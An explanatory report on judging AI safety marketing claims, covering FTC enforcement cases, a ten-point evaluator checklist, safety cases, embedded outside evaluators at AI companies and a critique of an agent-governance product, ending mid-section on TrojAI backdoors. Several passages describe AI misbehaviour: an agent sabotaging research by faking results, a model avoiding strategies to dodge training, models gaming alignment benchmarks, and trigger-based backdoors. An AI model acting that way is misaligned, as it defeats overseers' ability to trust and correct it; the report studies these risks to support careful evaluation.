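### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision makes facial recognition software that other companies build into products such as home security systems. Its website promised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces", and in sales presentations the company said its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision relied partly on public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, in which the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. As of December 2023, its algorithms weren't among the 100 best at recognizing two pictures of the same person. The *Complaint* also alleges that the "millions of faces" came from about 100,000 people,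 whose pictures the company altered to make more.

No ordinary test can establish "zero" bias. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 2 of 1,000 women and 3 of 1,000 men. The difference could easily be chance, but the test doesn't show that the true difference is zero. IntelliVision's claim that its system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" has a similar problem, since a photo that wasn't tested might fool it. The FTC alleged that the company's testing was insufficient for such an unqualified claim. A claim limited to test results, such as "In our test, 2 of 500 photos fooled the system," would be much easier to support.

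The word "bias" raised a different problem because people disagree about what it means. Ferguson supported the case but didn't want the FTC to decide that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every group. In the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) on IntelliVision, he reasoned that the company could have defined the term but chose not to, so it had to substantiate "all reasonable interpretations" of its claim, including equal error rates.

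### Workado's 98 percent

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company advertised it as "boasting a 98% accuracy rate", according to a website excerpt in the FTC complaint. The model inside the tool came from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and Workado hadn't built or trained it. The model's name on the site ended in "academic-detector".

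The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) reports that the model's developers had trained or adjusted it for academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. The model's accuracy was around 53 percent on AI-generated text that wasn't academic. The 98 percent figure may have been fair for essays, but it was almost useless to a marketing department.

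An FTC official said in the agency's press release that Workado's product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether this is right depends on what the 53 percent measures. The press release gives it as the accuracy on general-purpose content. If half of that content came from people and half from AI, 53 percent is close to guessing. But the analysis of the order applies the figure to AI-generated text, which would make it the share of such text that the tool caught. If the tool caught 530 of 1,000 AI texts and wrongly flagged only 50 of 1,000 human ones, its overall accuracy would be 74 percent. Workado's claim would be unsupported on either reading, but the FTC's figure also needs a definition.

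### DoNotPay, Rytr and the 2026 cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Three concerned promises of income from online stores, with AI mainly as a selling point. DoNotPay's advertising came closer to making a technical claim. The company advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time." The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had no lawyers of its own. "Robot lawyer" might be puffery by itself, but a court can check whether a legal document is valid.

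The case against Rytr was different because the FTC objected to what customers could do with the product. Rytr's writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input, and the FTC alleged that it gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak voted against bringing the case. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the Rytr order aside, saying that the complaint hadn't established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

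The FTC has continued to bring cases over false AI claims despite the reversal. Ferguson had supported the complaints against DoNotPay, Evolv and IntelliVision, and the FTC brought the Workado case in April 2025, after he became chairman. Its 2026 actions include one against Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities, and a settlement with Cox Media over "active listening", a service Cox marketed to advertisers.

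Companies can still be liable for helping others deceive. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), the lawyer Madison Fleischaker reports that the FTC has recently charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing materials for others to use, under a theory called "means and instrumentalities". For example, if a filter maker gives a consulting firm a brochure with an untested claim that the filter "stops 99.9 percent of attacks", and the firm passes it on to hospitals, the filter maker could be liable even though it never spoke to a hospital. This theory is narrower than the one against Rytr because the vendor wrote the false claim itself.

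### Claims made to businesses and investors

Most companies that sell AI safety products sell them to other businesses. Fleischaker notes that many of the FTC's recent cases about exaggerated AI claims also involve business customers, and that the same standards apply to them. IntelliVision's customers were manufacturers and large users of security equipment, and Evolv's included school districts.

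The same standard can still produce different results, because the FTC considers what a reasonable member of the audience would understand. It might expect a security engineer, but not the owner of a small dental practice, to ask which attacks a "99 percent" figure covers. But the engineer's expertise doesn't excuse a false figure. A manufacturer could know what a false match is and still not know that IntelliVision had trained its software on 100,000 people.

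The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats false claims to investors about AI as possible securities fraud. It brought its first such cases in 2024, against investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI. A safety company that tells investors it has "solved" hallucinations could therefore face action from the SEC as well as the FTC.

The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, which reviews whether national advertisements are accurate. It has criticized AI companies for demonstrations that suggest more than the product can consistently do, and for productivity claims based on users' impressions. Its decisions aren't legally binding, and its approval doesn't protect a company from the FTC. States enforce their own laws, as Texas did in its settlement with Pieces Technologies.

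### What the settlements required

| Company | Main duties | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Run a security program and have outsiders assess it every two years for 20 years | None |
| DoNotPay | Warn past subscribers about the service's limits; hold evidence before claiming to replace a professional | $193,000 |
| Evolv | Hold evidence for performance claims; let some schools cancel their contracts | None |
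| IntelliVision | Hold reliable tests before claiming accuracy or lack of bias | None |
| Workado | Hold and keep evidence for its claims; notify customers | None |

All five companies settled, so no court decided whether their claims were deceptive. The FTC's *Decision and Order* on Zoom includes the usual statement that the company "neither admits nor denies" the allegations, and Evolv's order has the same wording. The allegations are still informative, especially where they rest on something outsiders can check, such as Zoom's apology or the NIST results.

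Under the Zoom order, the outside assessor must identify the evidence examined and can't rely mainly on what Zoom's managers say. The same requirement would be useful for AI safety claims. But two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that it offered no remedy to harmed customers.

The FTC has limited power to get money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the part of the law later used against Evolv allows orders about present and future conduct, but not repayment for past violations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) therefore let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but did not refund what they had already paid. It excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying or had bought 15 or more. Holyoak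 thought even this exceeded the FTC's powers, while Ferguson thought it was just within them.

Workado's proposed order had the most useful term for readers of advertisements. It would require the company to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim about how well a detector works. The FTC later approved a final order against Workado. Each violation of such an order can cost a company up to $53,088, so repeating an unsupported claim is much riskier than making it the first time.

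### "Aligned" and "provably safe"

None of these five settlements depended on the words "aligned" or "provably safe", so we have to infer the FTC's likely view of those terms from its general rules.

Like "bias," "aligned" has several reasonable meanings. By Ferguson's reasoning, a company that sells hospitals an "aligned" assistant would need both a good score from human raters and evidence for other meanings a hospital could reasonably have in mind, such as that the assistant won't endanger a patient to please a doctor. His statement doesn't bind the FTC, but it rests on the agency's long-standing policy about claims with more than one meaning. The company could avoid most of the problem by publishing its definition next to the word.

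A company that calls its product "provably safe" claims both that the product is safe and that it has a proof of this. If the company has proved only a general limit on paracetamol doses, a hospital could reasonably think that the proof also covers patients with liver disease. The company could be liable for that false impression even though its theorem was correct. It might reply that hospital pharmacists know the difference, and that defense could succeed with an expert audience.

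### Whether enforcement discourages honest claims

Critics of enforcement can argue that these rules make honest companies say less. A startup that publishes a miss rate of 1.8 percent gives a regulator something to check, while a competitor that advertises "industry-leading protection" may avoid enforcement because the phrase is so vague. If lawyers respond by removing numbers from product pages, buyers lose the information they most need. The risk is greatest for words such as "bias" and "aligned", because a seller can't easily predict which meanings a regulator will consider reasonable.

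The FTC argues that false claims hurt honest sellers. When it announced the Workado case, an FTC official compared the company's detector to a coin toss and said that misleading claims make it harder for "legitimate providers of AI-related products to reach consumers". Akerlof's argument about used cars supports this view. If any seller can claim that its detector is 98 percent accurate, a company that has paid for a careful test gains little by publishing the result.

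The rules also allow claims based on modest evidence. The FTC considers the cost of testing and the benefits of a truthful claim, and a seller can limit the claim to what the test found. A small company that has tried 200 dangerous requests can safely write, "Our filter missed 4 of the 200 requests we tested." It would have trouble defending "Our filter stops 98 percent of attacks", which extends the same result to attacks that nobody has tried.

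The FTC therefore has the better argument on numerical claims. Its critics have a point about words whose meaning is disputed, although publishing a definition takes little effort. The main evidence for the critics' case would be honest companies withholding good figures for fear of the FTC, and nobody knows how often that happens.

### Lawful claims that still misinform

A claim can be legal and still leave people with a false belief. The simplest example is puffery, such as "world-class safety". The law assumes that ordinary buyers don't take such claims seriously, but some may.

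The audience can also change after publication. Engineers may correctly understand "formally verified policy engine" on a page written for them, but a manager may then copy the phrase into a presentation for a hospital board. The board then believes someone has proved the assistant's medical advice correct, although the seller never suggested this to its intended readers.

Even within the intended audience, the FTC doesn't hold sellers responsible for misunderstandings by an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment". If 20 of the 1,000 hospitals that read an advertisement misunderstand it, the seller may well escape liability, but those 20 may still rely on a protection they don't have.

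Research papers mostly fall outside advertising law. The FTC is unlikely to take an interest in a preprint that presents a new law of AI safety but isn't used to sell anything, however weak its mathematics. If a company uses the supposed law to sell a product, the company must have evidence for it.

Many claims that do break the law also go unchallenged for years. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for about four years before the FTC announced a settlement with the company in November 2020, and the FTC brought its case against IntelliVision six years after the company began making its claims in late 2018. A company's clean record with the FTC is therefore weak evidence that its current claims are true.

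## Checks an evaluator can run

Reading a product page takes ten minutes, questioning the seller takes an afternoon, and testing the product can take weeks. The ten red flags below run roughly from quickest to slowest to check, so an evaluator can stop after learning enough to decide. Each flag should be more common in unsupported claims than in supported ones, but any of them can appear in honest marketing. The list is a proposal, and nobody has measured how well it works.

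### 1. Counts in place of results

A seller may advertise 14 patents, 200 theorems or 50,000 tests without reporting what any of them showed. Patents are weak evidence that a product works. In *The Seven Warning Signs of Bogus Science* (2003), the physicist Robert Park complained that the US patent office had issued a patent for a physically impossible generator.

The evaluator should ask for the result that matters most to a customer. A good answer would be, "In 50,000 test conversations, the assistant revealed another customer's address three times." An advertisement for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine would fail this check if it mentioned only the product's 260,000 lines of machine-checked proofs. It would pass if it also named the property those lines prove.

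### 2. An absolute with no list of failures covered

A claim that uses "impossible", "cannot" or "zero" is a promise about every case, including cases nobody has thought of. An evaluator can ask the seller which failures the claim includes and which it leaves out.

Sellers can sometimes justify an absolute claim by removing an ability from the product. For example, a seller might say, "The assistant cannot transfer money, because it has no connection to the payment system. It can still quote the wrong balance." The second sentence makes clear what the promise does not cover. A check for absolute claims would also flag the encryption device that EADS advertised as "hacker-proof", although it was a solid product.

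### 3. A borrowed term with no definition or measurement

If a company promises to maintain "coherence" among AI agents, the evaluator can ask, "What was your system's coherence last Tuesday, and how did you measure it?" A good answer describes a procedure that would give two people about the same number if they followed it separately. It also includes evidence that systems that score better fail less often, since otherwise a customer has no reason to care about coherence.

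An evaluator would flag a writing assistant whose maker doesn't explain its "low-temperature mode". The maker could quickly resolve this by publishing the temperature setting and explaining what it does.

### 4. A rate without its cases

A claimed error rate should come with the number of cases tested, the definition of an error and a confidence interval. For example, a seller might say, "We found 12 wrong answers to 2,400 randomly chosen customer questions, or 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.9 percent. We counted an answer as wrong if it contradicted our refund policy." The evaluator should then ask to see one answer that barely counted as wrong and one that barely passed. These show how the seller applied the definition, which can matter more than its wording.

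The seller should also explain how it handled cases with no result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also criticized the sample size. In a small survey, one answer can noticeably change the result.

The prescription-checking system hallucinated on 10 of 213 prescriptions. A brochure that reported this only as "4.7 percent" would fail this check unless it linked to the study.

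### 5. One accuracy figure for two kinds of error

A single figure can hide one of the two kinds of mistake a filter makes, as with Evolv's scanners. The evaluator should ask for both the false acceptance rate (the share of bad cases the filter lets through) and the false rejection rate (the share of good cases it blocks), measured at the setting the customer will use.

An even better answer gives error rates for two settings, such as "On the strict setting, we miss 1 dangerous request in 100 and block 1 harmless request in 12. On the normal setting, we miss 4 in 100 and block 1 in 90." A school that wants to protect children and a publisher of crime novels could reasonably choose different settings.

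An honest maker might publish only the miss rate for a tool that flags urgent messages at a crisis helpline, because staff read every message anyway and a false alarm does little harm. The helpline still needs the false alarm rate to plan staffing.

### 6. A theorem without its assumptions

The evaluator should ask for the full statement of the theorem and an explanation of what makes each assumption true of the product. Suppose a proof assumes that an AI agent's actions are logged in the order they happen. A good answer includes which software enforces this order, how the company tested it, and what the product does if two entries arrive out of order.

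Evaluators can also check the assumptions behind arguments that contain no mathematics. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR had the company complete an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions the assessment would depend on. METR couldn't publish the responses, so readers don't know exactly what Anthropic confirmed.

IBM's 1998 cryptosystem would trip this flag because of its publicity, despite the sound theorem behind it.

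### 7. Outside review that is unnamed or unpublished

"Independently validated" means little without the reviewer's name and report. The evaluator should find out who paid for the review, whether the reviewer owns shares in the company, which version the reviewer examined, and whether the seller could change the report or stop its publication.

The full report matters because a reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the evidence for it. In the review mentioned above, METR agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests. A company could accurately advertise such a review as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" and still lead customers to think far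 too highly of the company's own report.

An honest company may withhold a security review because it describes weaknesses that engineers haven't fixed yet. The company can still name the reviewer, publish a summary and let serious customers read the whole report in confidence.

### 8. No known failures

The evaluator should ask, "What is the worst failure you have found, and what result would make you withdraw the claim?" A seller who can't describe any failure probably hasn't looked hard. A good answer includes an embarrassing example and a limit chosen in advance, such as "We will drop the claim if an outside tester gets more than 5 of 500 dangerous requests past the filter."

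Some simple products have no known failures. For example, a museum might offer a chatbot that can only choose among 40 answers written by its staff. The museum can check all 40 for errors, but it should still explain what would count as a failure, such as giving directions to the café when a visitor asks for the fire exit.

### 9. A computer-checked proof that outsiders can't inspect

An evaluator who wants to rely on a computer-checked proof needs the theorem, its definitions, the source files and the list of axioms. Printing the axioms takes a minute, but a specialist may need days to check whether the definitions match the advertised claims and whether the proof covers the code that customers run.

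An evaluator can ask a company that claims its product is formally verified for evidence that others can recheck. Ideally, the company publishes the verification files, instructions for rechecking them and a version number that matches the installed product. A company with trade secrets could instead give access to an expert the customer chooses. Some companies do verify their products without publishing the files. Chipmakers, for example, have formally verified arithmetic circuits for decades without publishing most of their designs.

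### 10. A secret method, or terms that forbid testing

A seller may have good reasons to keep a filter's design secret, but customers can test a filter without knowing how it works. An important check is whether the contract lets them test it and publish the results. A good contract explicitly permits both, with at most a short delay before publication so that the seller can fix dangerous flaws.

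Some useful products fail this check. Oracle's licenses have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results for its database software without permission, yet many large organizations depend on that software.

If the contract allows it, the customer can commission a test. A bank might take 300 dangerous and 300 harmless requests from its own records, keep them secret from the seller and set the pass mark in advance. At five minutes per answer, judging all 600 would take 50 hours. If the filter missed none of the dangerous requests, the miss rate for similar requests would be below about 1 percent by the rule of three. The bank would also need someone to keep rewording blocked requests, because a fixed set doesn't test the filter against an attacker who learns from each refusal.

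### Weighing the flags

Suppose 200 of 1,000 safety claims are unsound, meaning that the evidence doesn't support them as advertised. Suppose also that a flag appears in 60 percent of the unsound claims and 20 percent of the sound ones. It then appears in 120 unsound claims and 160 sound ones, so finding it raises the chance that a claim is unsound from 20 percent to 43 percent (120 out of 280).

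The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × P(flag | unsound) / P(flag | sound).

The odds that a claim is unsound start at 1 to 4, and a flag three times as common in unsound claims as in sound ones raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent. A second such flag raises them to 9 to 4, or 69 percent, if it is independent of the first. Independence here means that unsound claims with one flag are as likely to have the other as unsound claims without it, and that the same is true of sound claims.

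Many flags overlap. For example, a seller who writes only "99 percent accurate" leaves out both the number of cases and the second kind of error. If two flags always appear together, noticing the second leaves the chance that the claim is unsound at 43 percent. If they overlap partially, then among claims with the first flag, the second might be only 1.5 times as common in unsound claims as in sound ones, which raises the chance to 53 percent. An evaluator who treated all ten flags as independent could reach 99.99 percent, but that figure would be pseudo-rigorous because the flags overlap.

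In the same example, 80 of the 720 claims without the flag are unsound, so the absence of the flag lowers the chance that a claim is unsound to 11 percent.

These figures can help an evaluator decide whether a test is worth its price. Suppose a filter costs $100,000 and would be worthless if its maker's claim were unsound. If the chance of that is 43 percent, the expected loss is $43,000, so a $20,000 test that would reliably expose an unsound claim is worth buying. If the chance is 11 percent, the expected loss is $11,000, which is less than the price of the test. A hospital should also count the harm to patients, which could justify the test even at 11 percent.

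The 20 percent and the ratio of three are invented. Researchers could measure both by having one group mark the flags on 200 product pages while a separate group of specialists judged the evidence behind each claim. If a flag appeared on 24 of 40 unsound pages and 32 of 160 sound ones, the ratio would again be three, with a 95 percent interval of about 2.0 to 4.5. The chance that a claim with that flag was unsound would then be somewhere between 33 and 53 percent, so even a fairly large study would justify only rough weights.

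### Older lists

Park wanted to help people such as jurors, who may have to judge scientific claims they can't check. His signs of bogus science include taking a discovery straight to the media, blaming a powerful establishment for suppressing it, relying on anecdotes, and needing new laws of nature to explain an observation. Fadli's "Second Law of Intelligence" would be an example of the last sign. Another sign is an effect that is always at the limit of detection. Similarly, few customers could check a company's advertised rate of one severe error in 100,000 summaries.

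Park also distrusted discoverers who worked in isolation. This sign is unreliable for commercial AI, since companies often develop products in secret to keep ideas from competitors. *Seven Signs of Bogus Science* (2009), a blog post about his list, notes that some great discoveries broke the rules but that people remember them because they were rare. An evaluator also needs to know how common a sign is among bogus claims. However rare the exceptions are, a sign is useful only if bogus claims show it more often than good ones do.

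The mathematical physicist John Baez put his Crackpot Index online in the 1990s. It gives a theory one point for every statement widely agreed to be false, two for every clearly vacuous one, and 50 if its author calls it revolutionary but makes no concrete testable predictions. Although the points are partly a joke, adding them up can be a sound method. If each warning sign's score were the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, adding the scores would be equivalent to multiplying the ratios, which is correct if the signs are independent.

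The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* in 2008 to help readers decide quickly whether a paper was worth reading. One sign is that the result conflicts with a known impossibility theorem and the paper never mentions it. This sign works well for AI safety claims. For example, no software can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever delete a file. A seller who claims to do this for all programs is wrong, but one whose tool sometimes answers "unknown" may be right. Another sign is that the paper wasn't written in TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics, but this is almost useless now because a chatbot can produce TeX in seconds.

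All three lists are based on experience, and none included error rates when published. Some of the signs concern how a writer behaves, such as complaining of persecution, which is weak evidence of whether a product works.

Olteanu and colleagues deliberately offer questions about rigor instead of fixed criteria. For each facet of rigor, they ask whether researchers communicated their choices clearly and whether those choices were appropriate. Most of the ten flags cover only the first question. For example, if a seller clearly defines a "safe" answer as one without swear words, a hospital would still have to decide that this is the wrong definition.

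### Safety cases

A checklist can find missing pieces but can't show whether the pieces fit together. Engineers use a safety case for that. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.

Suppose a shop claims that its chatbot can't refund more than $500 on an order without a person's approval. It argues that the payment system rejects larger refunds unless a staff member signs in. Its evidence is a review of the code and 1,000 failed attempts to get around the limit. Because the shop has written down each step, a critic can find the weak one and ask whether the chatbot could issue two refunds of $400 on the same order.

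Buhl and colleagues sketch a much harder case, about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by faking results. To prevent this, the developers train it through debates in which two AI systems argue over an answer and people help judge them. The argument has four claims:

1. Training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which both debaters use their best strategies most of the time.
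2. In that state, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

If ε were 1 percent, the agent would get up to about 10 of 1,000 tasks wrong. This might be acceptable if each mistake wasted an afternoon, but not if one mistake could release dangerous software. The sketch therefore keeps the agent in a data center that has no outside connection and that the developers reset after each run.

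The argument also needs evidence that the agent isn't avoiding certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this, and they don't think the sketch currently supports a strong argument that an AI system is safe. These admissions make the paper more useful because other researchers can see which problems to solve. If a company published the same four steps with an invented value for ε, its safety case would be pseudo-rigorous.

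In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR doubts that checking companies' safety cases is the most urgent task. She thinks the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to develop their own hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Her objection is strong for the most advanced AI systems, where researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger. It doesn't apply to the refund limit, which is precise enough to check today.

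### How sellers can game a checklist

A weak product can have a faultless description, as Gutmann's imitation-leather encryption showed. A seller who knows the ten flags can delete the word "impossible", add a definition and report 10,000 test cases, all of them easy. The seller can also list harmless failures, such as "may use British spelling", and hire a friendly reviewer. Chatbots make most of this easy. Honest sellers who have never seen the list could then raise a flag almost as often as dishonest ones.

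Flags that a seller can remove by editing a page, such as absolute claims and patent counts, will lose their value first. A test on the customer's own secret cases is much harder to game, because the product has to work on cases the seller hasn't seen. Evaluators can also change their follow-up questions. A seller may have prepared a definition of "error" but probably not borderline examples.

AI companies face a similar problem when they evaluate their own models. Cotra points out that a model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to game them. She also argues that published evidence makes it easier to recognize incompetent or overly friendly evaluators. But a company may not let its evaluators publish it.

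### What embedded evaluators may publish

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies with access to confidential information. Two days before Anthropic announced its arrangement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. According to one of Reuters' sources, the information a company wants to protect can be what readers need to judge the risk.

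Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

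The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, without the wider access given to the embedded team. An evaluator who sees more confidential information will probably have more to leave out.

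METR has also used its right to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms Apollo announced. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI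 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project on how well OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It may tell readers whether the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and say whether OpenAI granted it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

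OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, who objected that the evaluators couldn't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

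If a company advertises that outsiders have assessed its models, a customer should read what the evaluators wrote about redactions and any access they lacked before relying on the conclusion. The customer should also check what the evaluators studied. A hospital can't use a report on whether a model tries to escape human control to estimate how often that model gets a dose wrong.

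## Two product pages checked line by line

Atomic Trust and Steward and Sync both sell software for controlling AI agents and tell customers that mathematics keeps the agents under control. Neither product seems to have a published outside test, and neither company seems to have replied publicly to criticism, so an evaluator has to start with the companies' own words.

Atomic Trust's website is hosted on a general-purpose service, which is a reason to check who wrote it. The company's *Terms of Service* (2026) and *Privacy Policy* (2026) list an address in Skowhegan, Maine, and email contacts at its own domain. Steward and Sync published its case in its own newsletter. Both made their claims in spring 2026 and may have revised them since.

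### Trust that always adds up to seven

Atomic Trust's *Governance Physics* states that trust is a conserved quantity, "like energy in physics". Every AI agent has a trust score, the scores always sum to K = 7.0, and one agent can gain trust only if another loses it. According to the page, this "isn't a design choice".

The sample code on the same page suggests that it is. A Python function adds up the scores, and an `assert` line then stops the program if the total differs from 7 by a ten-billionth or more. A programmer could change the law's constant by replacing 7.0 with 8.0 in the first line, but nobody can change the total amount of energy. Python also skips `assert` lines when run with the `-O` option, so the program would then continue with a total of 7.3. The real product may use a sturdier check, but this one doesn't make violations "mathematically impossible", despite the page's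 claim.

Atomic Trust's *We Believe AI Governance Should Be a Science* describes the approach more accurately: "If it can be a conservation law, make it a conservation law." The rule has a sensible purpose. According to Atomic Trust's home page, *A verifiable record of every AI decision*, scores in other systems drift upward until every agent looks trustworthy. A fixed total prevents that, much as grading on a curve stops a teacher from giving everyone an A.

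The agents' scores always add up to 7, so they can't measure how well the agents behave as a group. With n agents the average score is 7/n, which is 1 for 7 agents and 0.1 for 70. Atomic Trust's *Deploy a Governed AI Org in Under 5 Minutes* offers organizations of 5, 15 or at least 27 agents, and its *Flexible Plans for Every Scale* lists "unlimited" agents on the top plan. Suppose a bank lets an agent act without human approval if its score is at least 0.5. If scores can't be negative, no more than 14 agents can qualify, because 14 × 0.5 = 7.

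| Agents | Average score | Most agents that can score 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.40 | 5 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 7 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 14 |
| 27 | 0.26 | 14 |
| 70 | 0.10 | 14 |

According to Atomic Trust's *Atomic Pilot*, the scores "auto-rebalance to maintain K = 7.0" when a customer adds an agent. Going from seven agents to eight therefore lowers the average score from 1 to 0.875, even though the first seven have done nothing wrong. More dangerously, if a faulty update makes all seven agents leak customer data, the scores still sum to 7 and the average is still 1. Atomic Trust's *Governance Audit as a Service* includes a signed "Conservation Certificate", and the leaking agents would pass its check of the total.

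*Governance Physics* also lists five "geometric invariants" and, to the company's credit, labels the status of each. The only one labeled "theorem" is a well-known result in distributed computing: a group of at least 3f + 1 members can reach agreement even if f of them fail or lie. A group of 27 agents could tolerate eight such members. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the answer they agree on is correct. If all 27 run on the same language model, one flaw could affect far more than eight of them.

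Another invariant keeps the "concentration" of trust below 4/7. If concentration means the largest share held by any agent, a customer with a single agent can never comply, since that agent holds all seven points. Other terms have no clear meaning. Atomic Trust's *Wrap Any AI Agent. Govern Everything* sorts trust into crystalline, solid, liquid, gas and plasma phases, but doesn't explain how an agent in the liquid phase behaves differently from one in the gas phase.

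### The two displayed theorems

Atomic Trust advertises 1,026 theorems in Lean, and *Governance Physics* displays two of them. In ordinary notation, the first is:

if Σ score(a) = 7 before a transition, then Σ score(a) = 7 after it,

where both sums run over the same list of agents. The proof relies on a fact named `transition_preserves_sum`, which the page doesn't show. Its name suggests that it already says what the theorem is supposed to prove.

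That could be legitimate if the company defined a transition as moving points from one agent to another, since the total then stays the same by definition. A bank could prove in the same way that transfers between its accounts don't change its total deposits. Such a proof can catch programming mistakes in the rule, but it isn't evidence that the trustworthiness of real agents follows the rule.

The theorem as displayed is also too general, because it applies to any list of agents whose scores sum to 7. Suppose the list contains seven agents with one point each and leaves out an eighth with none. If one of the seven passes 0.1 points to the eighth, the listed agents have 6.9 points, but under the theorem they should still have 7. Requiring the list to include every agent would fix this. The company may have simplified the code for the website, which an evaluator could check in the source files.

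According to the second theorem, if an agent's "diversity" and "information" are both greater than zero, their product is at least a fixed threshold. This doesn't follow from those conditions. The page mentions an anomaly threshold of 0.20, but if both quantities are 0.1, their product is only 0.01. The same problem arises for any positive threshold T, since setting both quantities to √T/2 gives a product of T/4. The proof cites another fact that the page doesn't show. That fact or the definitions may supply the missing condition, but the fact could also be an axiom that assumes the result.

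The page is headed "1,026 Theorems. Zero Gaps." and lists 32 axioms. It also mentions "1 exploratory axiom" about gauge theory, a branch of physics, which may be one of the 32. Most sound Lean proofs need only the three standard axioms, so the company probably added at least 29 of its own. The number alone doesn't show whether the added axioms are harmful. For example, an axiom that no two records can share a digital fingerprint would sound reasonable but be false, because there are more possible records than fixed-length fingerprints. The command `#print axioms conservation_law` would show which axioms the first theorem uses.

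The description of a financial mathematics library on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, is a better model for describing such work. It includes the caveat that for one result in continuous time "only the easy direction is proved". Atomic Trust says that it hides nothing and that its core software is open source, although customers must request early access. Its *Blog* had a "Coming Soon" listing for an article explaining the Lean proofs. The article's title gave the number of theorems as 872, probably from an earlier stage of the project.

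### "100% TrojAI Detection"

Atomic Trust's home page advertises "100% TrojAI Detection" and, further down, "100% Adversarial Detection", a much broader claim. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence services, ran the TrojAI program to study trojans, or backdoors, which make an AI model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. In an example from IARPA's *TrojAI*, a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians could treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

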